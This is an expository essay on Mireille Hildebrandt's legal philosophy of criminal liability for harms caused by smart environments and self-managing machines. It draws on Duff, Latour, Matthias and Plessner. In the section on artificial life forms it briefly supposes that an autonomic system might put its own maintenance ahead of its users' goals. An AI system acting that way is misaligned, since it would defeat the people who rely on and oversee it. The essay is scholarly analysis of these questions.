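# Mireille Hildebrandt on criminal liability and responsibility in smart environments

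## Background: criminal guilt, the fair trial and machines that manage themselves

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt has written since 2007 about whom the state may punish when a network of household devices causes a death that nobody intended or foresaw. The candidates include the designers of the devices, the company that sold them, the person who lived with them and, more strangely, the network itself.

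Hildebrandt first worked on criminal law and legal theory at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and then on law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In *Ambient Intelligence, Criminal Liability and Democracy* (2007), she asked who has broken the law when connected machines made the decisions. In a 2011 chapter, she asked what an artificial agent would need before anyone could punish it. Both rely on a view of punishment and the trial that she had developed earlier for human defendants.

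### Criminal guilt

Lawyers usually split a crime into a guilty act, the *actus reus*, and a guilty mind, the *mens rea*. *Theories of Criminal Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of theft in English law. The guilty act is taking someone's property without consent, and the guilty mind is doing so dishonestly and intending the owner to lose it for good. The act typically includes a result, such as a death, and the prosecution must then show that the accused caused it. Failing to act can sometimes be enough, though legal systems disagree about when. Watching a stranger drown in a shallow pond, for example, is a crime in Paris but not in London.

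Philosophers of law also disagree about what causation is. Some treat it as a physical fact. Others argue that when a court names a cause, it is already judging who should fairly answer for the harm. Hildebrandt takes the second view and calls causality "a matter of attribution". The disagreement matters for networked devices because, if causation were simply a fact, an engineer with the right logs could in principle settle that part of the case.

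Criminal law distinguishes several grades of guilty mind. A person intends a result if bringing it about is one of her reasons for acting. She is reckless if she knows of a risk and takes it without justification. Negligence requires only that she failed to notice something that would have stopped a reasonable person. Some theorists want to keep negligence out of criminal law altogether because they think nobody is to blame for what she was unaware of. Others reply that a person may be unaware because she is arrogant or indifferent, and that people are to blame for arrogance and indifference.

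Hildebrandt mostly uses a different pair of terms, wrongfulness (the act was wrong in law) and culpability (the person deserves blame for it), which together make up criminal guilt in her account. Defences show why lawyers need both. Someone who fights off an attacker with proportionate force normally denies having done wrong. If a gunman threatens to shoot a woman unless she shoots a bystander, and she does so, she has done wrong, but she pleads that nobody could reasonably have expected more of her. The line is not always this clear, since a person can have good reason for an act and still wrong the one who suffers by it. But wrongfulness and culpability remain separate questions, and a court that convicts someone has normally decided both against her.

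It also has to base its answers on evidence. Under the presumption of innocence, the prosecution must prove guilt, usually beyond reasonable doubt. If it fails, the accused is acquitted without having to prove anything. The judges in *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935) called this rule the "golden thread" of English criminal law.

Strict liability makes whoever caused the harm, or sold the product, pay for it regardless of fault. Civil law has long used it, and this causes little controversy because damages are meant to repair a loss, whereas a criminal sentence is meant to leave the offender worse off. A conviction can also bar her from her profession or from voting. By convicting her, the state also declares that her conduct reflects badly on her. If she was not at fault, that declaration is false and in effect defames her.

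Another argument concerns fair warning. The legal philosopher John Gardner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to criminal liability for acts that surprise the person who performs them. His examples are a light-hearted remark that unexpectedly offends a guest and an oven that blows the fuses when its owner switches it on. People cannot avoid crimes they do not know they are committing. The owner of a house full of self-adjusting devices is in a worse position than the owner of the oven, because she may not have switched anything on.

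Strict criminal liability still exists. Fining a company for breaching a safety rule does much less damage than imprisoning a person, and it may protect many people. Hildebrandt herself says that wrongfulness and culpability are the default "at least in theory", and practice has moved away from that default. Duff, in *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, complains that many of the 1,750 offences created in Britain since 1997 are in statutes that are not otherwise criminal, and simply penalise a failure to meet the statute's requirements.

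### Duff on punishment as censure

That complaint comes from Antony Duff, the philosopher whose theory of punishment Hildebrandt adopts. Duff thinks of punishment as communication. The community censures the offender for a wrong and treats her as someone who can understand the censure and reply. At the trial she must answer the charge, by denying it or offering a defence. If she has no satisfactory answer, the punishment makes her confront what she did. Hildebrandt quotes his phrase for the relationship this presupposes, "reciprocal and rational engagement".

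Suppose a machine could identify culpable wrongdoers with perfect accuracy, and the state abolished trials and punished everyone the machine identified. Everyone punished would be guilty, but on Duff's view the punishments would still be defective because, without a trial, nobody would have called the offenders to account.

The two older justifications have no such difficulty with the machine. On the deterrent view, punishment is worthwhile because it discourages crime. People only have to adjust their behaviour to the threat; they need not come to think that the act was wrong. On the retributive view, the guilty deserve to suffer. The American theorist Michael Moore holds that their suffering is good in itself, which makes trials a way of ensuring that the right people suffer. A retributivist needs an offender who was to blame, but the offender need not be able to respond.

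Censure theories also had a political target. Günther (2014), in *Criminal Law, Crime and Punishment as Communication*, recalls that Andrew von Hirsch's version appeared when criminal policy treated punishment as an instrument. The theories have difficulty explaining why prison or a fine should be added to a guilty verdict, which already condemns the offender. Duff replies that hard treatment makes the offender face the wrong, which is plausible for some offenders but much less so for others. Hildebrandt does not need this reply to succeed in full, because her argument about machines depends on the theories' earlier claim that censure requires somebody who can understand it.

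Each theory of punishment raises a different problem when applied to machines, as a thought experiment retold in *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) shows. In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum imagined a computer program that manages a trust fund, and asked what could justify punishing it for embezzlement. If the aim is deterrence, he answered, nobody needs to punish the program, because its makers can build it so that it cannot steal. If the aim is desert, one could object that the program cannot make the moral judgements that desert requires. If the aim is to teach, Solum could not imagine what anyone might do to a program that would convey censure to it.

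The first of these answers holds up least well today, because it assumes that designers can rule out the wrong in advance, and they cannot promise that for software that alters itself. The third is closest to Duff's view, and it does not depend on how well the designers do their job.

### The fair trial

Hildebrandt's 2002 Rotterdam dissertation, *Straf(begrip) en procesbeginsel*, dealt with the meaning of punishment and the value of the principle of trial. She wrote it in response to the settlement of criminal cases by consent. If the state and the accused can simply agree on a penalty, something is lost along with the trial, and explaining what is lost requires a theory. She later met a version of this problem in machines.

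Hildebrandt uses the relational conception of law, which René Foqué and A.C. 't Hart set out in a Dutch book of 1990. She contrasts it with two rivals. On a critical conception, criminal law exists to restrain the state, which would punish people with or without law. On an instrumentalist conception, criminal law is a tool with which the legislature can pursue any policy. The relational conception combines the two functions and holds that they are inseparable, because the same law that gives the state its power to punish also limits that power. A court may convict, for example, but only after a procedure in which the accused can contest the charge.

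Hildebrandt insists that the functions are inseparable because anyone who separates them can then trade one for the other, giving up a little protection for a little more crime control. Such trades would make sense if the right to a hearing were an external burden on a power that was complete without it. But if the hearing is part of the power, imposing a penalty without one is a different act, not just an easier way of doing the same thing.

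In Hildebrandt's view, a defendant may dispute both the facts and whether what he did should count as the crime charged. She cites a case that reached the European Court of Human Rights in 1995, in which a husband had pleaded that forcing sex on his wife was not rape under the common law. He lost, and the proceedings settled what counted as rape as well as what he had done. The case is a good example partly because his plea was so unattractive, and the hearing was still worth having even though it was right to reject the plea.

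The fullest early statement is *Trial and 'fair trial'* (Hildebrandt 2006), a chapter in the second volume of *The Trial on Trial*, which Duff edited with Lindsay Farmer, Sandra Marshall and Victor Tadros. The volume starts from the idea that a trial calls a defendant to answer a charge and, if she is responsible, to account for her conduct. In the passage that Perlego's *Trials* reproduces, Hildebrandt argues that the trial identifies an offender and protects defendants against abuse of state power. Identifying the offender involves much more than "a mechanical search for the truth", because it includes censure of the act. A fair trial is therefore "constitutive for and restrictive of" the right to punish, and the continental tradition, with its investigating judges and written files, can realise this model as well as the Anglo-American contest between two parties. Hildebrandt and Gutwirth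 (2007) applied the same idea to juries, proposing fair-trial principles as constraints that help jurors reach a sound consensus.

Hildebrandt openly ties the relational conception to constitutional democracy, and presents it as both a description of such a system and a standard for it. A sceptic could object that this is convenient, since any practice that doesn't fit the description can be treated as falling short of the standard. Her answer is that we can't tell in the abstract whether a particular criminal law joins the two functions, only by examining it.

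### Ambient intelligence and autonomic computing

In the 2000s the European Commission and a number of companies spent heavily on research into ambient intelligence, their name for surroundings that monitor people, predict what they want and adapt without being asked. The technology was still mostly at the planning stage. Objects would carry wireless tags, which readers connected to online databases would scan. Sensors and cameras would continuously record movement, temperature and sound, and software would search the recordings for patterns.

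In Hildebrandt's example, the software might find a correlation between the length of the pauses in someone's typing and when she gets up to make coffee. It could then predict quite accurately when she will make coffee, from a habit she was unaware of. Nobody programmed the prediction, and she did not ask for it. Hildebrandt also quotes, with some distance, a more cheerful picture from Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine. He imagined a toaster that recognises its owner, exchanges data with the refrigerator about the bread supply, tracks calories and repairs itself.

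Such a toaster would be of little use without its connections to other devices. The capacity to learn and adapt arises in these connections, and an investigator could not trace it to any single device. Hildebrandt calls this distributed intelligence. She distinguishes ambient intelligence from the older artificial intelligence project that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked in 1972. Ambient intelligence borrowed techniques from that field for the more practical purpose of adapting an environment to its user.

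Smart environments would be unbearable if people had to keep giving them instructions. This is why autonomic computing, IBM's term for systems that configure, repair and manage themselves, is important. The term refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate, temperature and hormone levels without conscious effort. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess set out the programme in 2003. In a house run this way, machines collect data, draw inferences and make adjustments, and the residents are never told about most of it.

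Engineers value a self-managing system because it works without its users being aware of what it does. This causes difficulty for criminal lawyers, because intention and recklessness both depend on what a person was aware of.

### Three kinds of agent

How much a machine's independence matters to the law depends on the kind of independence. Koops and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, where an agent is, broadly, anything capable of action.

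An automatic agent, such as a heating timer that comes on at six every morning, carries out a fixed program that somebody set beforehand.

An autonomic agent is given its goal from outside but can change its own program to reach that goal more effectively, so its behaviour is not entirely predictable. The article's example is a computer that initiates, negotiates and concludes contracts without its owner's knowledge. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison had earlier called such computers autonomous, but Koops and colleagues deliberately classify them one level lower, as autonomic. Being autonomic does not imply being conscious.

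An autonomous agent sets its own goals and the principles by which it deals with others. The word's Greek roots mean "self" and "law". An adult human being is the standard example, and in 2010 Hildebrandt and her two co-authors knew of no machine that qualified. They think autonomy requires self-consciousness, the capacity to reflect on one's own actions, which depends among other things on symbolic language. They consider animals with a central nervous system conscious but not self-conscious. They leave open whether machines might one day become self-conscious.

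This sense of "autonomous" is stricter than the ordinary one. Computer scientists commonly call a program autonomous if it reacts to changes and finishes its task without a user's intervention, and much merely autonomic software passes that test. The stricter sense combines choosing goals, reflecting on one's acts and being conscious of oneself. These go together in human adults, but it is not evident that they must do so in machines, and a system that could choose goals but lacked the other two abilities would have no clear place in the scheme. Reflection is the part that matters for criminal law, because a defendant who cannot consider an act as her own cannot answer for it.

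## 2007–2010: who is to blame when a network causes harm

### The bread delivery

Hildebrandt's 2007 article centres on an example in which a fridge signals to a toaster that the bread has run out. The toaster signals back that the householder will want toast at seven the next morning, and the devices order a loaf from a supermarket, which delivers it to the house next door. The neighbour has been up until three in the morning writing a paper, and he assumes the loaf is his because his own smart home usually has bread delivered at about that time. He eats some and dies because he is fatally allergic to one of the ingredients.

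Hildebrandt then varies the story so that the householder checks the fridge herself and orders by phone. Either she or the supermarket makes an ordinary mistake with the house number. Liability now depends on what one person did and knew. If the householder knew about the allergy, she might face a charge of culpable homicide, or of murder if she also had a motive.

Now suppose she ordered online and a bug in the web server mixed up the addresses. A prosecutor could still investigate whoever wrote the software and whoever ran it. But the programmer had never heard of the neighbour, and a bug is usually evidence of carelessness at most.

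In the last version, the fridges exchange data. The network has a record of the neighbour's allergy and registers that the bread has gone to his house. An alarm could have sounded, or the fridge holding the bread could have locked itself, but neither happened. The death now looks like a failure to act, but it is hard to say whose, because the information that would have saved him was in the network and no human had it.

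A prosecutor may have a stronger case here than Hildebrandt allows. Negligence does not require awareness, and a designer who let fridges share allergy data without building in a warning might well count as negligent. She would presumably reply that the capacity to warn arose from the interaction of many devices and no single designer built it, so it is unclear which designer should have thought of it.

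### Three possible reactions

Hildebrandt considers three responses to such cases. The first is to reject a world partly run by self-managing machines, on the ground that it would mean the end of human civilisation. The second is to insist that only people act, and to make whatever argument is needed to find a human culprit somewhere in the chain. She adopts the third, which is to rethink democracy and the rule of law so that they take account of what things do.

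Hildebrandt takes the alternatives seriously. She agrees that if machines ran everything, human society as we know it would be over. If ambient intelligence never arrived on any scale, lawyers could handle the occasional case by looking for a person to blame. In 2007 nobody could tell what would happen, so her choice is partly a hedge. She regards constitutional democracy as a historical achievement that people could lose, and she wants lawyers to work out how to keep it before the technology is everywhere.

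### Actants

Hildebrandt borrows the word "actant" from the French anthropologist of science Bruno Latour so that she can describe the bread case without assuming that only people act. An actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a state of affairs. Latour uses the word to describe what people and things do without considering why, so calling a fridge an actant does not imply that it has intentions. Hildebrandt adds a test from Pierre Lévy, a philosopher of cyberspace, who identifies an actant by the difference it makes within a network. By this test, a person, a device and the whole network can all be actants, depending on the level at which an effect arises.

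Lévy also prefers not to speak of causes. He writes that there would be no fish without water, but the sea might have contained only algae and molluscs. A household network similarly makes some events possible without determining which of them occur. Hildebrandt concludes that when an effect emerges from many connections, it makes little sense to single out one device as the cause.

Courts have faced a similar problem before. When a man who smoked all his life and was also exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer, epidemiologists can calculate the odds for each hazard, but nobody can establish which of them caused his tumour. Lawyers have coped, mainly in civil cases, by shifting the burden of proof. Hildebrandt accepts the comparison. In her view, it shows that lawyers were already distributing risks when they claimed to be discovering causes, and smart devices make that pretence harder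 to maintain.

But Hildebrandt also thinks that learning systems may raise a new problem. Engineers cannot always explain the solutions these systems produce. The designers wanted a system that would find what they had not thought of, so the surprises do not come from misuse. She writes that "their unintended consequences were intended as such". She takes this as a reason to doubt that the designers' intentions settle the matter, but it could equally be a reason to blame them. Someone who deliberately builds a machine to do unforeseen things knows they are taking a risk, which is close to recklessness if the risk is unjustified.

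Stalder (2000), in *Latour's Pandora's Hope (review)*, had already pointed out a well-known weakness in the vocabulary of actants. Latour had argued that the combination of gun and person kills, not either one alone, and that intentions belong to institutions made up of humans and non-humans, not to either separately. Stalder found this a powerful analysis but politically dangerous. If acting means only having an effect somewhere, then everything in the chain is equally responsible, and responsibility "vanishes".

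Hildebrandt replies that an effect counts as an act only if it makes a difference relevant to the issue at stake, which in her example is the neighbour's death. The toaster's estimate of breakfast time therefore doesn't count, but the misdirected delivery and the missing warning do. This test shortens the list of suspects without ranking them. The supermarket, the fridges and the neighbour's own trusting habits all made a relevant difference, and the test gives no reason to treat a person on that list differently from an appliance, which was Stalder's worry. To answer it, Hildebrandt has to use the older notions of wrongfulness and culpability, which she keeps.

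### Why not convict somebody anyway?

One option is to hold whoever designs, sells or uses the network strictly liable. Hildebrandt thinks this may work for compensation or breach of contract, but that in criminal law it would violate the presumption of innocence, because the court would declare someone guilty without establishing who was to blame.

A court might blame a single component of the network, human or mechanical. Hildebrandt compares this to searching a murderer's brain for the part that did it. We hold the person responsible, even though her act somehow emerged from a succession of brain states. Similarly, a smart fridge is smart only as part of its network. Hildebrandt accepts that several people or devices may each be liable for the same death, but she objects to censuring any of them for what only the network brought about. The comparison is limited, however, because a murderer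 is a person who can answer a charge, and it is not obvious that a network of fridges has any equivalent.

The remaining option is to leave such harm to civil law and let the victims sue. Hildebrandt thinks this would only shift the problem, because it could create a market for dangerous technology that is free from criminal censure, where whoever could afford the damages would in effect set the rules. A rich enough company could treat a certain number of deaths as a running cost. This is her best argument for keeping criminal law involved, and it applies most strongly to the companies that introduce such networks.

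The brain comparison suggests that a court could punish the network even if no component is to blame. Hildebrandt takes this idea seriously and states two conditions. Whoever is punished must be sensitive to censure and capable of standing trial. Both conditions follow from the view, which she shares with Duff, that punishment is a form of communication. An offender who is not sensitive to censure cannot learn from being punished. One who cannot stand trial cannot contest the charge, and what the state then imposes is discipline, as one disciplines a dog.

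In Hildebrandt's view, an artificial intelligence that was merely conscious would not qualify for blame, any more than an animal does. She left open whether networks might one day become self-aware, perhaps in unfamiliar ways, such as a sense of being in several places at once.

The people in the network may have an excuse, because they were unaware of what it would do, and the network itself cannot stand trial. In that case, Hildebrandt writes, "we should think twice before introducing the technological infrastructure" that produces such results. This gives little guidance, because she does not say who should think twice or how much harm is too much when nobody can be held responsible for it. But the warning does shift attention from the night of the death, when nobody could have known, to the earlier decision to install the system, which identifiable people made.

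### Machines that make the offence impossible

Designers might also prevent the offence. Hildebrandt imagines two versions of a car that measures its driver's alcohol level. If the driver is drunk, one version flashes a red light on the dashboard for as long as she keeps driving, and the other will not start. Hildebrandt calls such effects technological normativity, meaning the way a device induces, enforces, inhibits or rules out behaviour. The warning light is regulative, because the driver can ignore it, as she can ignore a speed limit. The locked ignition is constitutive, because she cannot drive without obeying the rule. Law has constitutive rules too, such as the requirement to register a marriage, without which the couple are not married. But a legal ban on drunk driving can only be regulative, because it cannot physically stop a drunk person from driving.

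Hildebrandt rejects the idea that people need the opportunity to commit crimes to exercise their moral judgement, because nobody could explain that to a victim. She is concerned that when a device stops a car from starting, the driver never gets to argue in court that the law did not forbid her conduct. If no legislature chose the device, citizens also had no say in it. She thinks these losses are worth accepting for traffic safety, but has "serious doubts" about systems that would block particular individuals because software has calculated that they are more likely to offend.

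### The accountability gap

Hildebrandt returned to the problem with Koops and Jaquet-Chiffelle in *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010), which grew out of a 2009 report for FIDIS, a European research project on identity. They ask whether the law should recognise software agents, robots, online pseudonyms and avatars as persons, since these operate at a growing distance from the people behind them. Companies, and in some legal systems ships, already have legal personhood, which means they can bear rights and duties. Much of the article reviews earlier proposals, three of which apply directly to the bread case.

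The oldest of the three comes from Karnow (1996), a former federal prosecutor in the United States. *Liability for Distributed AI* considers networks of programs that make decisions nobody foresaw, some of which will be brilliant and others "pathological". According to Koops and colleagues, Karnow argues that the pathological decisions come from the same capacity as the brilliant ones, not from bugs, and that engineers who made the programs predictable would make them useless.

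This undermines civil liability too, including strict liability, because a claimant must still show a legally relevant cause. Courts usually look for a cause whose harmful result was reasonably foreseeable. Koops and colleagues give the example of a man who breaks his friend's bicycle, so the friend has to walk to the supermarket and a car hits him. The accident would not have happened if the bicycle had been intact, but a court would probably blame the collision and not the man who broke the bicycle. Karnow thinks that when a changing group of programs is involved, a court could choose a cause only arbitrarily. He proposes a "Turing Registry" of certified and insured agents, which would pay for damage without anyone having to establish its cause. Koops and colleagues point out that somebody must still identify the agent that did the damage, and Karnow says that these agents change form and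 have no stable boundaries.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the wider problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer is responsible for a defective machine, and an operator for a machine that works as its manual describes. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither may have enough control over it. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for the resulting cases, in which nobody can justly take responsibility for what the machine did.

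One of his examples is a robot dog that learns it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. Another is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it cannot improve without making mistakes. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will become nearly optimal in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

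Somebody decided to sell a lift that would make mistakes, even though nobody controlled the particular outcome. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling it, but he calls this a different point. It may be the main point for criminal law, and it is where Hildebrandt's warning about infrastructure applies. Matthias says that giving up such machines is "not a realistic option", so he thinks the law has to adapt, whereas Hildebrandt treats the decision to introduce them as still open.

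In his 2007 dissertation, Matthias argued that machines themselves might fill the gap. A machine could earn money, insure itself and learn from court decisions. He also thought that punishing it could serve retribution, provided the victim felt satisfied. Koops and colleagues find him persuasive on contracts and, up to a point, on compensation, but not on punishment, because retribution as criminal lawyers understand it does not consist in a victim's feelings. A stronger objection is that if satisfaction were enough, punishing an innocent person would also serve retribution, as long as the victim believed that person was guilty.

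The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner argues in *Rights of non-humans?* (2007) that treating something as a person is a way of dealing with uncertainty about it. We do so when neither side can predict the other and each has to form expectations. He sees no compelling reason to reserve this treatment for human beings and organisations. According to Koops and colleagues, he does not go as far as Latour, because he requires a candidate to have some minimal ability to handle meaning, which adaptive software and domestic animals have and stones presumably lack. The law could then grant different degrees of personhood for different purposes.

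Teubner opens with the rats of Autun, which a church court tried in 1522 for destroying the barley crop. Koops and colleagues reply that making animals and trees legal persons seems a "categorical mistake", because they cannot explain their behaviour in court. This reply is too broad. It would also rule out legal personhood for ships, and even the limited personhood that Koops and colleagues are willing to consider for software that would need a human representative. The objection holds against criminal liability, where the accused has to answer for herself, but not against a status that only allows an entity to own money and be sued for it.

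### Three stages, and two kinds of liability

In 2010 Koops and his colleagues proposed a response in three stages. In the short term, courts should stretch existing law. If a software agent malfunctions and buys a camera for more than its price limit allows, a court can treat the agent as a tool and the owner's general intention to trade as consent to the purchase. This consent is a fiction, since the owner may not know that the contract exists, but the group thought the approach worked well enough at the time.

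In the medium term, as agents become less predictable, the fiction may place too much risk on owners. Legislators could then give agents limited personhood and strict liability. Each agent would appear in a public register, keep a small commission on each transaction, and use this money and insurance to pay damages or administrative fines. It would not be liable for moral or criminal wrongs.

Full personhood for machines is a long-term prospect and would require them to become self-conscious. If they did, Koops and colleagues think they could be guilty of crimes and could claim what the article calls "posthuman" rights. Koops and colleagues expect self-consciousness to emerge, if at all, from a distributed network rather than a humanlike robot. They add that such machines might be the ones to decide whether to recognise us as persons.

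Until then, they propose to divide liability for the same harm. A machine with limited personhood would be liable in private law, and another legal subject, one capable of autonomous action, would be liable in criminal law. In the bread case, the network's insurance might compensate the neighbour's family while a prosecutor separately tried to show that some person or company was at fault. The family could be paid without anyone being convicted, which removes one temptation to convict somebody on weak grounds. But if everyone involved was blamelessly unaware, the prosecutor would still have nobody to charge.

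It is also unclear who the other legal subject may be. Koops and colleagues list human beings, corporations and public bodies, but earlier in the same article they group organisations with animals and ships, as entities that cannot act intentionally and whose criminal guilt is therefore difficult or impossible to establish. They do not explain how a company could meet a standard that a software agent fails.

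## 2011–2014: what an artificial agent would need before it could be punished

Hildebrandt published two more chapters on the problem in 2011. One of them, *Criminal Liability and 'Smart' Environments*, is the last chapter of *Philosophical Foundations of Criminal Law*, a volume that Duff edited with Stuart Green. Later writers who cite this chapter say little about its argument. For instance, Gless (2017), in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person*, cites it only to support the remark that criminal liability for robots has so far seemed out of the question.

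The companion chapter, *Autonomic and autonomous 'thinking'* (2011), appeared in *Law, Human Agency, and Autonomic Computing*, a collection that Hildebrandt edited with Antoinette Rouvroy. Coeckelbergh (2012), who reviewed the collection, reported that the chapter relates the conditions of criminal accountability to autonomic computing. He asked whether such computing erodes people's capacity to act autonomously, for example because they are unaware of what is going on. He also doubted that the collection's subject was urgent. One contributor, the philosopher Don Ihde, had argued that autonomic computing did not exist yet, and Coeckelbergh wondered why anyone needed to discuss it if it was only a system administrator's dream.

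In *Eccentric Positionality as a Precondition for the Criminal Liability of Artificial Life Forms*, Hildebrandt (2014) conceded that autonomic computing was still "more of a vision than a reality". She thought lawyers should still consider it, because a machine with something like human autonomy would have far-reaching legal consequences. She asked what such a machine would need before a court could blame it.

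### Artificial life forms

Hildebrandt writes of artificial life forms so that readers won't picture a humanoid robot. She expects artificial life, if it comes, to emerge from many programs working together, with no physical boundary around them. Such a life form may be hard to recognise as a distinct thing.

Hildebrandt draws on the biologist Francisco Varela and the artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels to say what makes something alive. For both, a living system sustains itself, changing its structure as its surroundings change while remaining the same system. Steels adds that an agent, unlike an instrument, has its own interest in continuing to exist. He concluded in 1995 that no robot was yet autonomous in this sense. But a plant is autonomous in this sense, so the term now covers far more than it did in her 2010 article with Koops and Jaquet-Chiffelle, which reserved it for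 agents that reflect on what they do. She therefore needs a separate account of human autonomy.

Engineers might create an artificial life form without meaning to. Hildebrandt thinks it not altogether improbable that an autonomic system that keeps defining itself and maintaining its own borders will acquire a self, and that it may at some point put its own maintenance ahead of its users' goals. She doesn't explain how maintaining itself would give a system a self. The word "self-management" may make that step look smaller than it is, since even a thermostat regulates itself without having a self.

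### Plants, animals and people

Her account of human autonomy comes from Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher who published his main work on plants, animals and human beings in 1928. He classified living things by their positionality, which is how they relate to their surroundings and to themselves. The classes are analytical, and he accepted that a real organism may fit more than one.

A plant has no centre. It responds to its surroundings through all its parts and has no nervous system to combine what happens to them into one experience. Plessner called plants "dividuals" and warned against reading a soul or a hidden plan into their growth. Hildebrandt applies this warning to smart technology, which might resemble a plant more than an animal.

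An animal with a central nervous system does have a centre, from which it perceives and acts. It can learn from the past and anticipate what comes next. It both has a body and is a body, but it is unaware of the difference because it cannot step back from the here and now. Hildebrandt grants that dogs and cats seem very capable of missing a companion, but in her view they cannot think about the loss as a loss.

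People also have a centre, but they can look at themselves from outside it, from the position of others. Plessner calls this capacity eccentric positionality. Hildebrandt thinks it depends on language, and she illustrates it with a small girl. An adult points at the girl and says "you are Charlotte", then points at herself and says "I am Mireille". The girl copies her, pointing at herself and saying "you Charlotte", then at the adult and saying "I Mireille". Correcting her does not help until she realises that she is "you" to the adult and "I" to herself. Because what these words refer to changes with the speaker, she cannot learn them as labels and has to see herself from the adult's position.

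The same capacity allows what Hildebrandt calls double anticipation, for which she cites earlier work with Koops and De Vries. A person can foresee both what others expect of her and how they will interpret what she does. A driver who considers leaving the scene of an accident knows that the injured cyclist expects help and what the witnesses will think of her if she drives off. A dog may learn that stealing a sausage leads to shouting, but on this account it has learned only that one event follows another and doesn't know how its owner sees the theft.

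### The four conditions

In 2007 Hildebrandt had required two things of anyone the state punishes, sensitivity to censure and the ability to stand trial. The 2014 chapter works out what an artificial life form would need before it could be criminally liable:

1. It must be identifiable as a single unit that perceives and acts. Hildebrandt relates this to the *actus reus*, since a guilty act has to be somebody's act.
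2. The harm or danger must be attributable to its action. This is the requirement of causation.
3. The harm must have been foreseeable to it when it acted. This overlaps with causation, and it also bears on wrongfulness and culpability.
4. It must be capable of double anticipation, so that it can foresee how others will read its behaviour. This too belongs to wrongfulness and culpability.

A dog that bites a postman meets the first two conditions, because it is a single animal and its bite caused the injury. It may also meet the third, if it has bitten people before and has some expectation of what follows. It fails the fourth, so nobody can blame it.

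An adult who punches the postman normally meets all four conditions. She need not have thought about how the punch would look to other people, because the fourth condition only requires that she be capable of it. Hildebrandt also says that an accused person *should* have been aware that her act was wrong, not that she actually was, which leaves room for negligence.

The network in the bread case might do better than the dog on the third condition, since it held the information about the allergy. But it does worse on the first, because its distributed intelligence makes it rather like a plant. It may also change its structure while the case is pending, so a prosecutor would have to say which devices made up the accused and whether the same accused still existed at trial. Hildebrandt raises the related question of whether the life form is the computing system alone, as a kind of brain, or everything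 the system runs, as a body.

So the machines that first prompted her question seem to lack the centre they would need before they could see themselves as others do. The 2010 article imagined a distributed network becoming self-conscious, but Hildebrandt doesn't explain how it would acquire a centre.

Once Charlotte has mastered "I" and "you", she has begun to see herself from someone else's position, but no court would try a three-year-old. Hildebrandt says only that the four conditions must be fulfilled, so there may be others. Or the fourth may be a matter of degree, in which case a court would have to know how much is enough. A court would face the same problem with an artificial agent that had the self-awareness of a toddler.

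Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, also conclude that present robots are not fit to be punished, but they draw on Locke and Kant. They argue that a person is conscious of her own past and knows that she could have acted otherwise. A robot lacks this consciousness, cannot think of itself as morally responsible and cannot understand retributive punishment, though they allow that future machines might have these capacities. Their test and Hildebrandt's could give different results for a machine that foresaw other people's reactions very well but kept no memory of what it had done. None of her four conditions mentions memory, though it would be strange to censure a defendant for an act she was incapable of remembering.

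Companies do not fit the four conditions well. As Gless and colleagues explain, Germany does not recognise genuine criminal guilt in companies, and German writers object that a company cannot act or realise that its conduct is wrong. In the United States, courts have convicted companies for more than a century. Hildebrandt's fourth condition fits the German position, yet she lists companies among the persons who can commit crimes if the law provides for it. The difficulty about companies in the 2010 article therefore remains.

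### Why unpredictability is not enough

If neither the programmer nor the user could have foreseen a machine's decision, Hildebrandt sees no sense in holding them liable for it. But she does not accept that this alone makes the machine the right defendant.

A machine's unpredictability may weaken the case against the people involved, but it doesn't make the machine liable, because it doesn't give the machine the capacities a defendant needs. An earthquake may also surprise everyone, and the earth can't be tried in court. Animals act on their own initiative and surprise their owners, but any liability falls on the owner.

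The comparison with animals is awkward for her first point, because the law sometimes attributes harm to people who could not have foreseen it. An owner, for example, may have to pay for such a bite. Hildebrandt could reply that these cases usually concern compensation rather than guilt. But guilt may not require foresight of the particular decision either. Gless and colleagues argue that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone may be enough for negligence. Because they think such robots do a lot of good, they would limit liability to operators who fail to take reasonable measures against the risk. If they are right, prosecutors would have nobody to charge in far fewer cases than Hildebrandt's argument suggests.

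### Dennett and the appearance of a mind

It is not obvious how a prosecutor could prove that a machine met the fourth condition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests a simple answer. People take what he calls the intentional stance when they treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this helps them predict what it will do. A chess player does this when she assumes that the computer wants to protect its queen. On Dennett's view, as Hildebrandt presents it, there is no point in asking whether the computer "really" wants anything.

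This matters because she thinks a person must be able to tell urges from second-order desires, which are desires about those urges. Gless gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and asks herself whether she ought to wish she didn't. Gless also reports that the criminal lawyer Kurt Seelmann, not entirely seriously, once drafted an offence for "E-persons" that included second-order desires in its definition. The penalties were a lifelong electronic pillory or, in milder cases, up to a week without power.

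An autonomic system monitors its own states, so one could say that it has beliefs about its beliefs. If describing it this way made it easier to predict, a follower of Dennett could conclude on that basis alone that it was eccentric.

Hildebrandt replies that Plessner would not have been satisfied with a machine that merely displayed intentions. She doesn't think he would have ruled out eccentricity in something non-biological, but on his view it makes no sense to attribute intentions to a system without conscious self-awareness. The system would need first-hand experience of standing at a distance from itself.

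No court has access to that experience, even when the defendant is human. Hildebrandt therefore proposes deliberately misreading Dennett's intentional stance as an experiment. People would treat an artificial life form as if it had a mind and see whether it met the resulting expectations.

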